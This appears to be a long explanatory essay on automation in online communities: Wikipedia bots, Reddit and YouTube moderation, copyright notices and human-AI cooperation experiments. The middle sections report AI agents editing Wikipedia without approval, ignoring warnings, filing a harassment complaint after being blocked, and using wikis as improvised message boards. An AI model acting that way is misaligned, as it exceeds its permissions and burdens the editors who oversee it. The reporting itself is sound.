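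RussBot and Cydebot undid each other's edits because an administrator recorded a decision in only one of the two places that needed it. In August 2009, editors decided to move articles from the category "Super NES games" to one with the console's full name. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move them but forgot to remove an old notice that redirected the long name to the short one. RussBot's task was to follow such notices, so it moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. Both bots were working correctly. RussBot's operator noticed the problem, removed the notice and suggested a change to Cydebot that would prevent a repeat.

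The fastest conflict came from a bug in CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links. In July 2016, it instead deleted part of the reference on some pages, while its edit summaries still described the edits as source rescues. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. After several editors complained, the operator disabled CyberBot II, fixed the bug and restarted it.

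The number of reverts is a poor measure of harm here. AnomieBOT made many of them, and without it the references would have stayed broken and perhaps attracted less attention. The operators of AnomieBOT and CyberBot II agreed completely about what both bots should do.

A bug fix does not help when operators disagree about that. Mathbot also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a term. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links in articles, and other bots replaced them. But mathematicians found the links useful for keeping track of their subject. The argument lasted two months and ran to 17,500 words. Mathbot then followed the guidelines in the public lists and kept a separate set of lists for the mathematicians on pages meant for editors.

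Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. Some took far too long to settle, but each involved a bot operator whom others could find and persuade.

### When ClueBot NG stopped working

ClueBot NG, the most prolific vandalism-fighting bot on English Wikipedia, uses machine learning to recognise damaging edits. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that in mid-2012 the bot was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Without a person's help, it can remove only the most obvious vandalism.

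In the first half of 2011 the bot went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, the typical time before someone reverted a bad edit nearly doubled. A smaller share of edits got reverted during the outages, but editors eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

So people could still do the bot's work, but more slowly, and readers saw vandalism for longer. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, automatic systems stopped buying in financial markets and nobody replaced them in time. Wikipedia could manage because a bad edit can wait a few hours without setting off others. The result dates from 2011, though, and a long outage today could be worse if volunteers have since lost the habit of checking for obvious vandalism.

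Bots seem to matter less for problems that take judgement to fix. *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* (Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,473 quality problems in Wikipedia articles from detection to repair. The number of bots editing an article had no effect by itself on repair time, but problems were repaired faster in articles with more human contributors. Repairs took longer when editors cited policies to justify their changes, possibly because people cite policies mostly when they disagree.

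### What fast rejection did to newcomers

Conflicts between bots were rare and mostly harmless. The greater harm from automation may have been to new editors, who did not know the rules. Wikipedia had about 56,400 active editors in March 2007, and the number then fell for years. Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether the quality of new editors had declined or Wikipedia had become worse at keeping good ones.

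With help from Wikipedia volunteers, Halfaker and colleagues classified a sample of newcomers by their first edits, without seeing when the edits were made. From 2006 onwards, the share acting in good faith stayed fairly steady at about four in five. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good-faith newcomers who had one of their first edits reverted rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The researchers had the impression that most of these rejections came from misunderstandings about Wikipedia's norms.

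Software made many of these rejections quicker and less personal. Some came from bots, but most from people using tools such as Huggle, which shows a suspicious edit and lets the user approve or reject it with one click. Among good-faith newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted with an automated tool rose from zero in 2006 to 40% in 2010.

A revert lowered a good-faith newcomer's odds of staying by about 39%, after adjusting for factors such as how much they had edited and when they joined. If a tool had made the revert, the odds were about 88% lower still, though this estimate is very imprecise and the data are consistent with a reduction anywhere from 3% to 99%. Retention also fell most sharply when these tools were only starting to spread, so they can hardly explain the whole drop.

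The evidence about what happened after a revert is clearer. Under a widely cited Wikipedia convention, editors are supposed to make changes boldly, revert changes they dislike and then discuss the disagreement. Halfaker and colleagues checked how often experienced editors replied when a newcomer they had reverted wrote on the article's discussion page. In 2010, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time. Users of Twinkle, a tool that adds buttons to the ordinary website, averaged 53%, while Huggle users averaged 7%. None of the major bots could reply, yet 918 newcomers made 2,250 attempts to start a discussion with an automated editor that had reverted them.

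The bots and the Huggle users followed the rule about reverting but skipped the conversation that was supposed to follow. Experienced editors know that a bot will not answer, and they can contact its operator instead. A newcomer may see only that somebody has removed their work and will not explain why.

Software can also direct people's attention without making the decision. Wikipedia later introduced a system that scores how likely each edit is to be damaging and marks suspicious ones with coloured dots in the list of recent changes. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied the system in 23 language editions by comparing edits that scored just above the threshold for a mark with edits just below it. Because the thresholds were arbitrary, edits on either side should have been of nearly the same quality, so a sudden jump in reverts at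 a threshold was probably due to the mark.

Editors reverted marked edits more often, and the increase was especially large for edits by established editors. Without the marks, reviewers tend to look harder at unregistered users and people with no profile page, so they can overlook damage by others. Third editors were also less likely to undo reverts of marked edits, which suggests that the marks led to fewer unjustified reverts.

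The study did not measure whether newcomers stayed longer, and it would have counted a wrongful revert as fair if no third editor noticed it. The scoring system was biased against unregistered users, who made 94% of the edits near its highest threshold. The findings support using a machine to flag edits for people to judge, but they do not show that Wikipedia had solved its problem with newcomers. Other platforms face a similar choice about how to use machines in moderation.

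### An AI agent that edited at human pace

The rules for bots are written for a program with a narrow task and an operator who has applied for permission. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia with neither a narrow task nor an operator who had applied. It wrote several new articles, including one about Long Bets, a site for long-term predictions. The text was good enough to pass a casual check, but the volunteers who review new articles recognised it as machine-written and raised the problem on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude, and it stated on its profile page that it took responsibility for checking its own work.

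The episode exposed a gap in Wikipedia's rules, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article on the blog The Wikipedian. Rules against bot-like editing target speed and volume, because older bots did the most damage when they made many bad edits quickly. This agent edited about as fast and as much as a person. Some editors argued that the existing rules still covered it, whatever technology it used, while others pointed out that a slow agent could also do harm. Editors did not need to settle that question before one of them blocked the account, because another rule already prohibited people from using AI to generate new articles.

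About a week later, the blocking editor asked the agent what it had been for. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator, although nobody had asked for the name. It later posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, citing Wikipedia's conduct rules. Editors then had to spend time on the complaint, and administrators removed the account's remaining right to post on its own discussion page.

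When CyberBot II went wrong, editors wrote to its operator, who switched it off and fixed it. In this case, editors did not know whether the agent had named the right person as its operator, and Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing people's identities made it awkward to ask. The agent's promise to take responsibility did not help, because an agent cannot repair its own software in response to a complaint or lose standing among other volunteers as an operator can.

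It was also unclear how much the agent had done by itself. After the ban, it published a blog post about its treatment. Gizmodo reports that the operator called the ban an overreaction and admitted he "might have suggested" the post. Editors can read an approved bot's application to see what its operator asked it to do, but they had no such record for TomWikiAssist. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had changed many articles and ignored warnings. Administrators blocked it too.

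Later that month, English Wikipedia adopted a broader restriction on using language models to write or rewrite articles. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, reports that this followed a flood of AI-written drafts, some gibberish and others plausible but containing invented facts. The restriction applies to people who paste in a chatbot's answer as well as to agents, so editors do not have to prove who or what controlled an account. They still have to recognise machine-written text, which will become harder as the models improve. The restriction also barely covers agents that do other work, such as checking references or rearranging categories, which Wikipedia has long approved for bots.

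### Unapproved edits and heavy traffic

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that AI agents it believed OpenAI had operated had edited its wikis without approval and sent its servers large amounts of automated traffic. It had started investigating after other organisations reported similar activity. A month earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents used other wikis as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). This acknowledgement makes the Foundation's conclusion more plausible, but OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked about the Wikimedia findings.

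The edits did little harm. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), citing the statement, reports that none appeared on pages that general readers see and that almost all were tests. The Foundation considered some of the others potentially malicious, but found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

The agents' traffic was a bigger burden. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that they made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. The Foundation said this "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. It did not claim the agents were the only cause, and the public evidence does not show how much of the load they caused.

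Bot approval offered no protection, because nobody had applied for it and most of the activity was reading. The limit of one edit every ten seconds does not restrict how many pages a program may read. The Wikimedia Foundation has separate policies for automated readers, but like bot approval, they work best when operators identify themselves. Without that cooperation, the Foundation's own staff had to find out who was responsible, months after the outage. The Foundation asked AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify, so that owners can choose how the agents use their services.

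Disguised traffic also makes it harder for the Foundation to tell how many people Wikipedia still reaches. Tech Digest reports that AI crawlers, many of them posing as human visitors, inflated Wikipedia's visitor numbers while human traffic fell by 8%. Wikipedia depends on some human visitors becoming editors, including the volunteers who review new articles and take over when a bot stops working.

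## Automated moderation: machines applying rules that people must interpret

Wikipedia's bots mostly enforce rules about links, categories and obvious vandalism, which need little interpretation. Social media platforms also ban harassment, hate speech and trolling, and whether a post breaks one of these rules can depend on who wrote it, to whom and why. Platforms use machines to apply these rules too, because people cannot read every post.

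Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. A comment there can pass through the following steps.

1. Moderators write a rule, such as a ban on racist language.
2. One of them turns the rule into a list of words for AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts and comments against patterns the moderators have chosen.
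3. Someone makes a joke that begins "fellow europoor here", about being a European who will not get fit before spring. AutoModerator finds "europoor" on its list and removes the comment.
4. AutoModerator can send the author a notice that gives the reason.
5. The author can ask the moderators to restore the comment.
6. A moderator reads it, sees a joke and approves it.

The comment is real and comes from *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit's moderation records. *Think about it like you’re a firefighter* (2025) describes a single review queue for items that AutoModerator flags and items that users report, so a moderator may also find such a comment without an appeal. YouTube's process is similar but relies on trained classifiers as well as people. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the creator of a removed video has 30 days to appeal, and a person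 then upholds or reverses the decision.

### How a written rule loses its exceptions

The failure to recognise the joke arose at step 2. People who ban racist language seldom mean to ban jokes about oneself, quotations or news about racism. They don't list these exceptions because a human reader would recognise them, so the person who writes the filter has no list to work from.

MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) gives the example of 2016 discussions of Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women's genitals. A filter for obscene words would remove posts that quoted the remark, even though it was the subject of the discussion. A trained classifier can learn some exceptions from examples, but rare ones may hardly appear in its training data.

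### Why an accurate classifier removes so many innocent posts

A classifier can label about 99% of posts correctly and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. The classifier flags 9,500 of the 10,000 bad posts (95%) and 9,900 of the 990,000 good ones (1%). If the platform removes everything flagged, 51% of the 19,400 removals are mistakes.

If a share p of posts break the rules, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of removals that are wrong is (1−p)·f / (p·c + (1−p)·f). This share rises as violations become rarer, even if c and f stay the same.

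| Posts that break the rules | Bad posts removed | Good posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

Some serious offences are about as rare as those in the last row. Rosen (2020), Facebook's head of integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content. This figure counts views rather than posts, so it only roughly indicates how rare such posts are. Even when 1% of posts break the rules, a platform that wants no more than one in ten removals to be wrong needs a classifier that flags only about one in 940 of the posts that follow the rules.

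If everyone whose post was wrongly removed appeals, along with a tenth of those whose posts did break the rules, there will be 10,850 appeals. A reviewer who decides 200 a day would need 54 working days to get through them. Checking all 19,400 flagged posts before removing any would take 97 days, and reading the full million would take 5,000. So a platform can avoid nearly all the wrongful removals with less than twice the reviewer time that appeals would take, provided that harmful posts can stay up while they wait for review. YouTube normally has reviewers check many flagged videos before removing them, and they clear millions every quarter.

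Few people appeal. In one quarter of 2020, YouTube received appeals against less than 3% of its removals. At 3%, 19,400 removals would lead to 582 appeals, about three days' work for one reviewer. Even if every appeal succeeded, 9,318 wrongly removed posts would stay down. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is accurate.

### What AutoModerator saved and what work it made

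Chad Birch, a volunteer moderator, wrote AutoModerator to help him moderate a gaming community, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied its use for *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019) by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 others, including moderators of communities with millions of subscribers.

AutoModerator took over much of the dull work and kept some upsetting material away from the volunteer moderators, who needed the help. Between March and October 2018, Reddit's moderators and their tools removed about 17.4 million submissions, or 22% of the total. One moderator of two large picture communities told MIT Technology Review that he would be lost without AutoModerator. It cannot analyse images, but he has it check titles for patterns that spammers use.

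But someone had to keep the patterns up to date, and few volunteers had the skill. Moderators could also find it hard to tell why AutoModerator had removed something, according to the summary of the interviews in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024). Tsvetkova and colleagues add that moderators had to exchange many messages with people AutoModerator had wrongly banned, and conclude that the tool does not necessarily reduce their workload. The interviews show that it moved some of the work from reading posts to maintaining filters and answering complaints, but they cannot establish whether it saved time overall.

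Moderators usually fixed a bad filter only after it had made mistakes. *ModSandbox* (2022) proposes a way to predict a filter's errors before it goes live, so that people would not have to report them.

Alipour and colleagues measured how often moderators disagree with AutoModerator, other bots and each other. They collected 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content from 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about it. About one decision in seven was in a disputed case, and nearly half of those were in cases that involved a bot.

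In disputed cases, bots that acted first removed the item 95% of the time, while human moderators who acted first approved it 69% of the time. When a bot made the first decision and a person made the last, the person usually restored what the bot had removed.

These figures come mostly from political and controversial communities that chose to publish their records, so they may not hold for Reddit as a whole. A mistake also becomes a dispute only if a second moderator looks at it, so the figures are not error rates. In political communities, filters removed harmless comments for words such as "idiot", even when the writer was talking about themselves, and moderators rarely restored these comments.

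*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a system designed to help moderators with appeals by making banned users provide more information before their appeal reached a moderator. During a four-month trial in a Reddit community of over 29 million users, moderators saw only 30% of the appeals and less than 10% of the abusive ones, but granted about as many as before. This suggests that most of the users who gave up had weak cases, though we can't tell from the number granted whether some with good cases gave up too.

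### Evasive wording

When people know that a platform filters a word, some replace its letters with symbols, and others use a substitute such as "unalive" for "kill". Once the substitute becomes a convention, human readers understand it immediately, but the filter misses its meaning.

The old filter then does more harm relative to its benefit. Suppose it removes 100 abusive posts and 20 innocent ones a day, so that one removal in six is wrong. If abusers switch to a new spelling in 80 of those posts, the filter removes 20 abusive posts and the same 20 innocent ones, and half of its removals are wrong. People who set out to abuse others have a reason to test what gets through, while innocent writers often don't know the filter exists and so keep using the word.

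Moderators can respond by adding the new spellings or matching a shorter string of letters, but short strings also occur in unrelated words. In 1996 a filter at the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from registering, because the town's name contains an obscene word. Alipour and colleagues found the same type of error on a gaming subreddit that had banned transgender topics. AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string presumably added to catch slang or altered spellings.

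### Automated copyright notices

In copyright enforcement, machines often both file complaints and act on them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, protects online services from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. The user can send a counter-notice, and the service must then restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues.

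Congress gave copyright owners the job of finding infringements because they know what they own, but it did not foresee that they would hand the job to software. Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Karaganis and Urban (2015).

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests sent over six months, nearly all to Google's web search. Every request in the sample appeared to be automated. Law researchers read each one and checked what it targeted.

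In 4.2% of requests, the targeted material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. That implies about 4.5 million mismatched requests in the full set (margin of error: 2 million to 7 million). Another 28.4% raised other doubts. Over 15% of requests may not have identified the work or the offending material clearly enough, and some senders kept reporting sites that had closed long before.

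About one request in fourteen raised a question of fair use, which under US law lets people use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism and parody. Whether a use is fair depends on its purpose, how much of the work it takes and its effect on the market. A program can detect a song in a video, but that does not establish whether the video is a parody of the song.

A court might have upheld many of these "questionable" requests. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the press applied the figure to all takedown requests, when the sample came mostly from requests sent to Google. The objection is fair, since most of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed still received few notices and had people review them. Google helped fund their study but had no say in its methods or results.

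People who sent takedown requests did no better than automated systems. Urban and colleagues sampled requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses and did not appear to be automated. They had serious doubts about 70.2% of the requests. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and none of that person's requests concerned copyright, but the figure was still 36.8% when those requests were excluded.

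The harm from automation here is that a request could go from detection to removal without anyone reading it, rather than a higher error rate. Joe Karaganis, who co-wrote the study, told TorrentFreak that the scale of automated notices had made meaningful human review "difficult or impossible". Large services that received millions of notices had to process them automatically too. The law relied on counter-notices to correct mistakes, but the services described them as impractical and rare, and none appeared in either sample.

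### When reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. The following months serve as a natural experiment, since the companies lost reviewers for reasons unrelated to how well their software worked.

In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained why it let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be innocent. Removing only what its remaining staff could check would have been accurate but left more harmful videos online.

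The table combines YouTube's reinstatement rates with removal totals from TheWrap and appeal totals from MyJoyOnline.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |

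Removals doubled, while reinstatements roughly quadrupled. The doubled success rate is good evidence that the software made more mistakes without human checks, as YouTube had expected. That September, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that the machines had been less precise than people (Tubefilter, 2020).

It is much harder to say how many more mistakes there were. The reinstated videos were only 1.4% of removals, but most creators never appealed, and those who did may have had better cases than the rest. Creators also had less reason to appeal because YouTube did not issue strikes, its penalties against a channel, for most videos removed without human review.

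Besides changing the number of reviewers, YouTube deliberately accepted less accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The same software with a different threshold would have produced different results. The early months of 2020 may also be a poor baseline. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube had removed nearly 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, so the increase over a year was only 27%. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 YouTube stopped counting appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, in its appeals total.

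In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen reported that Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech from April to June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter. He attributed the increase to better software for several languages, so the increase does not measure the effect of losing reviewers. Facebook acted on less material about suicide and self-injury, where it relied heavily on people. The software could not replace them, so harmful posts stayed up.

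Facebook also could not always offer appeals. EFF, a digital-rights group, examined the effect on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Instagram recorded no appeals that quarter. In the category of child nudity and sexual exploitation, it had restored about 16,200 posts after appeals in the first quarter. In the second quarter it restored 10, although it removed about half as many posts as in the first. Unless the software had become far more accurate in three months, many wrongful removals must have gone uncorrected.

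A platform can sometimes find its own mistakes. Facebook restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content that quarter, none of them because of an appeal. That was 6% of such removals, up from 3% the previous quarter, but the figures do not show whether Facebook made more mistakes or looked harder for them.

Platforms could settle such questions by having people recheck a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed. The European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses them by requiring platforms to tell users why they removed a post and whether they used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must also involve people in decisions on complaints and publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. Such an indicator can mislead if it covers all posts. The classifier in the worked example classifies 98.96% of a million posts correctly,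 but users would learn more from knowing that 51% of its removals are wrong.

### What people cannot do as well

Despite these mistakes, few large platforms could go back to human review alone. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software found 95% of the videos YouTube removed in the spring of 2020. Harm from a violent video grows with each person who sees it, so a correct decision may come too late if it takes two days. Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot is also faster than human editors.

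Machines can also spare people from viewing harmful material. Facebook could not let reviewers handle the most graphic posts at home, so it brought a small number of reviewers back to the office, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). Software can match known images of child abuse without anyone looking at them again. Such cases seldom include innocent exceptions, so little is lost when software applies the rule.

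Consistency is a more mixed benefit. AutoModerator always treats the same words the same way, while human moderators often disagree. In Alipour and colleagues' records, more than half of the decisions in disputed cases were made in cases involving only people. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average been a moderator for 51 days longer, so experience may explain part of the disagreement. But a filter that misclassifies a joke will do so in every community that uses it, with no second program to reach a different decision.

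### Language models as moderators

Language models should avoid the crudest of these errors, such as mistaking "entrenched" for a forbidden topic. In August 2026, Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, a set of tools that use language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule moderators have written in ordinary language. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub will eventually replace the parts of AutoModerator that enforce rules. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities and promised to keep existing arrangements until the replacements had proved effective.

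Automated moderation may still struggle with harder cases. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a subreddit's name, description and rules, along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. They used 24,000 cases, half of them disputed and half ending in removal. They scored the models with macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing on this balanced set scores about 0.5.

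The best model, a version of Meta's Llama, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 where people and bots had disagreed. Where people had disagreed with each other, it scored 0.51, which is barely better than guessing.

Newer models would probably score higher, since those in the test were small or have since been overtaken. But reading better does not help much when the answer depends on facts outside the text, or when the moderators have not agreed on what their rule means. The models judged the comment alone, while the moderators could see the rest of the conversation, and about 40% of the comments were in the records only because someone had put the whole thread under review. The test also treated the last moderator's decision as correct, although another moderator had disagreed with it.

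Consistent with this evidence, Reddit considers Rules Hub not yet ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators can test a rule on old posts before turning it on, which might have exposed the problem with the "tren" filter, and they can read logs of why the system acted. They also choose whether the system sends suspected violations to the review queue, holds them back or removes them automatically. Moderators must read every flagged post in the queue. Automatic removal saves that time, but moderators then rely on users to notice mistakes and appeal.

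## Legibility: knowing who is a machine and what it will do

Legibility is how easily people can find out what they are dealing with, why it acted as it did, and what it will do next. A log of why a moderation system removed a post covers only the second of these. A machine can be unclear on any one of the three while the other two are clear.

- People may not know what the actor is. In a trust game discussed below, undisclosed bots kept their promises more reliably than people did, but the other players could not tell who the bots were.
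- People may not know what it will do next. Drivers at a dead traffic light can see that a marked robotaxi drives itself, and can guess why it has stopped, without knowing when it will move.
- People may not know why it acted. Wikipedia's editors knew that CyberBot II was a bot and could see that it would delete the same reference again, but its edit summaries described the deletions as rescues.

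### Motion that reveals its goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and with confidence.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express the second inference as a probability, P(goal | motion so far). They assume that observers expect efficient movement, so a goal becomes less likely the more effort the robot would have wasted if that were its goal. In a simplified form,

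P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(goal) · exp(−w),

where P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The waste, w, is the cost of the motion so far plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest path from the start. The full version considers every way of finishing, not just the cheapest.

Suppose two cups stand 30 cm apart, and a robot's hand starts 36 cm back from the midpoint between them. The robot has to pick up the right-hand cup, but at first both cups seem equally likely to be its target. Every 5 cm of movement adds a penalty of 1. The hand can go straight to the cup or first swing further to the right.

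| First 13 cm of movement | Waste if the goal is the right cup | Waste if the goal is the left cup | Probability of the right cup | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | 0 cm | 5.2 cm | 74% | 39 cm |
| Further to the right | 5.1 cm | 15.1 cm | 88% | 44 cm |

The straight path is more efficient and more predictable, but it makes it harder to tell which cup the robot is reaching for. An observer would not be 88% sure until the hand had moved about 20 cm along it. The detour makes the path 13% longer but gives a person working beside the robot an earlier chance to reach for the other cup.

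By this formula, an even wider swing would be clearer still, because the calculation allows for only two goals. But a real observer may suspect that the robot has some other goal or has broken down. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports experiments in which exaggeration helped people up to a point, beyond which they became confused and less confident. The planner therefore needs a limit on how far the motion can depart from what people expect.

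Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that legible and predictable motion also improved collaboration between people and a robot on a physical task. The thesis extends the same mathematics to deception, since a planner that can make the robot's real goal look likely can also make a false goal look likely.

A self-driving car that is going to give way could use the idea by braking earlier than it needs to. But the method requires a goal to reveal, so it would not help before the car's software has chosen what to do.

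### Predicting a machine as if it were a person

People often predict what others will do by imagining what they would do themselves, which can mislead them about machines. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with several smaller open-source models in a repeated game. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated at a high rate either way, or cooperated more when partners changed.

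People adjust their predictions when they know they face a machine. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes an experiment with a game in which each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Fully rational players who expect each other to be fully rational choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and many more chose zero. Disclosing that an actor is a machine can therefore change an interaction even if the machine behaves exactly as before.

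### What disclosure does to cooperation

The best-known experiment on this is by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, 350 with another person and 348 with a learning program called S++. They told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a program, and told the rest the opposite.

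People who played with the bot cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for those who played with a person. But people cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one. This effect of belief was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted through the 50th. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the bot by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage.

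The bot's own learning may have prolonged the effect. S++ keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can get, and it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. The estimate fell further when partners knew they were playing a bot. In an extra test, the researchers told 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these people behaved much the same as those who had not received this advice.

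Later experiments with language models found similar effects. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, let ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who received the payoffs. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, 49% of people cooperated when ChatGPT decided for the other person, compared with 56% when the other person decided. In a trust game, 62% trusted their partner when ChatGPT decided for the partner, compared with 74% when the partner decided.

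Selfishness cannot explain all of this, because the study also found a difference in a coordination game, where players benefit from making the same choice. In that game, 60% of people picked the most common option when playing with ChatGPT, compared with 69% when playing with a person, so knowing that they faced a machine made people harder to predict.

Problems with knowing who is a machine can arise even when no machine is present. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people in groups of three who had to agree on how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the other players' screens labelled some of them "AI". Players could not see their own label, so it could not have changed how they bargained.

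In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human. Most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined, but they were also part of the final deal less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%). The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. Someone who sends an agent to bargain for them could therefore get a worse deal even if the agent bargains exactly as they would.

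### When the penalty shrinks

People do not always cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 234 people, most of whom knowingly played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. Those playing the model cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat with it before each game. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, though this difference faded in later games.

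A likely reason is that the model was easy to predict, so it mattered less to people whether it was a machine. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first.

The penalty can also disappear if people can't single out the machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and a bot in a group that contributed to a shared fund. Players saw only the group's total. Labelling the bot as an AI instead of a human changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, if at all. This result doesn't apply to the many institutions that show who did what.

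Experience can even reverse the bias, as *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) shows. In its trust game, a player with 10 points asked two candidates a question and could then give the points to one of them. The points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. In the first study, human candidates returned 11.4 points on average, while candidates that were GPT-4o bots returned 19.1.

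When icons showed which candidates were bots, players chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53% in the first two rounds. In the last five rounds, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The icons discouraged players from choosing bots at first but then helped them learn that bots returned more.

Machines may have to behave noticeably better than people before experience overcomes the bias, which could explain why 50 rounds were not enough in the 2019 experiment. Jiang and colleagues' bots were much more generous than people, and players saw the amounts after every round. In the bargaining experiment, the "AI" players were really people and behaved like everyone else, and the gap showed little sign of closing in ten rounds. These games differ in too many ways to be sure of this explanation.

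Bots can also be useful when they have a different role from people. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that groups with identifiable cooperative bots did no better than groups of only people. But one openly identified bot succeeded by suggesting links between cooperative players and leaving out defectors.

### Recognising machines without a label

People may need disclosure because they can fail to spot machines even when it should be easy. In Jiang and colleagues' game, bots' messages averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. When at least one candidate was a bot, always choosing the longer reply would have picked a bot 95% of the time. Without labels, players picked a bot in only 63% of those rounds, even in the second half of the game.

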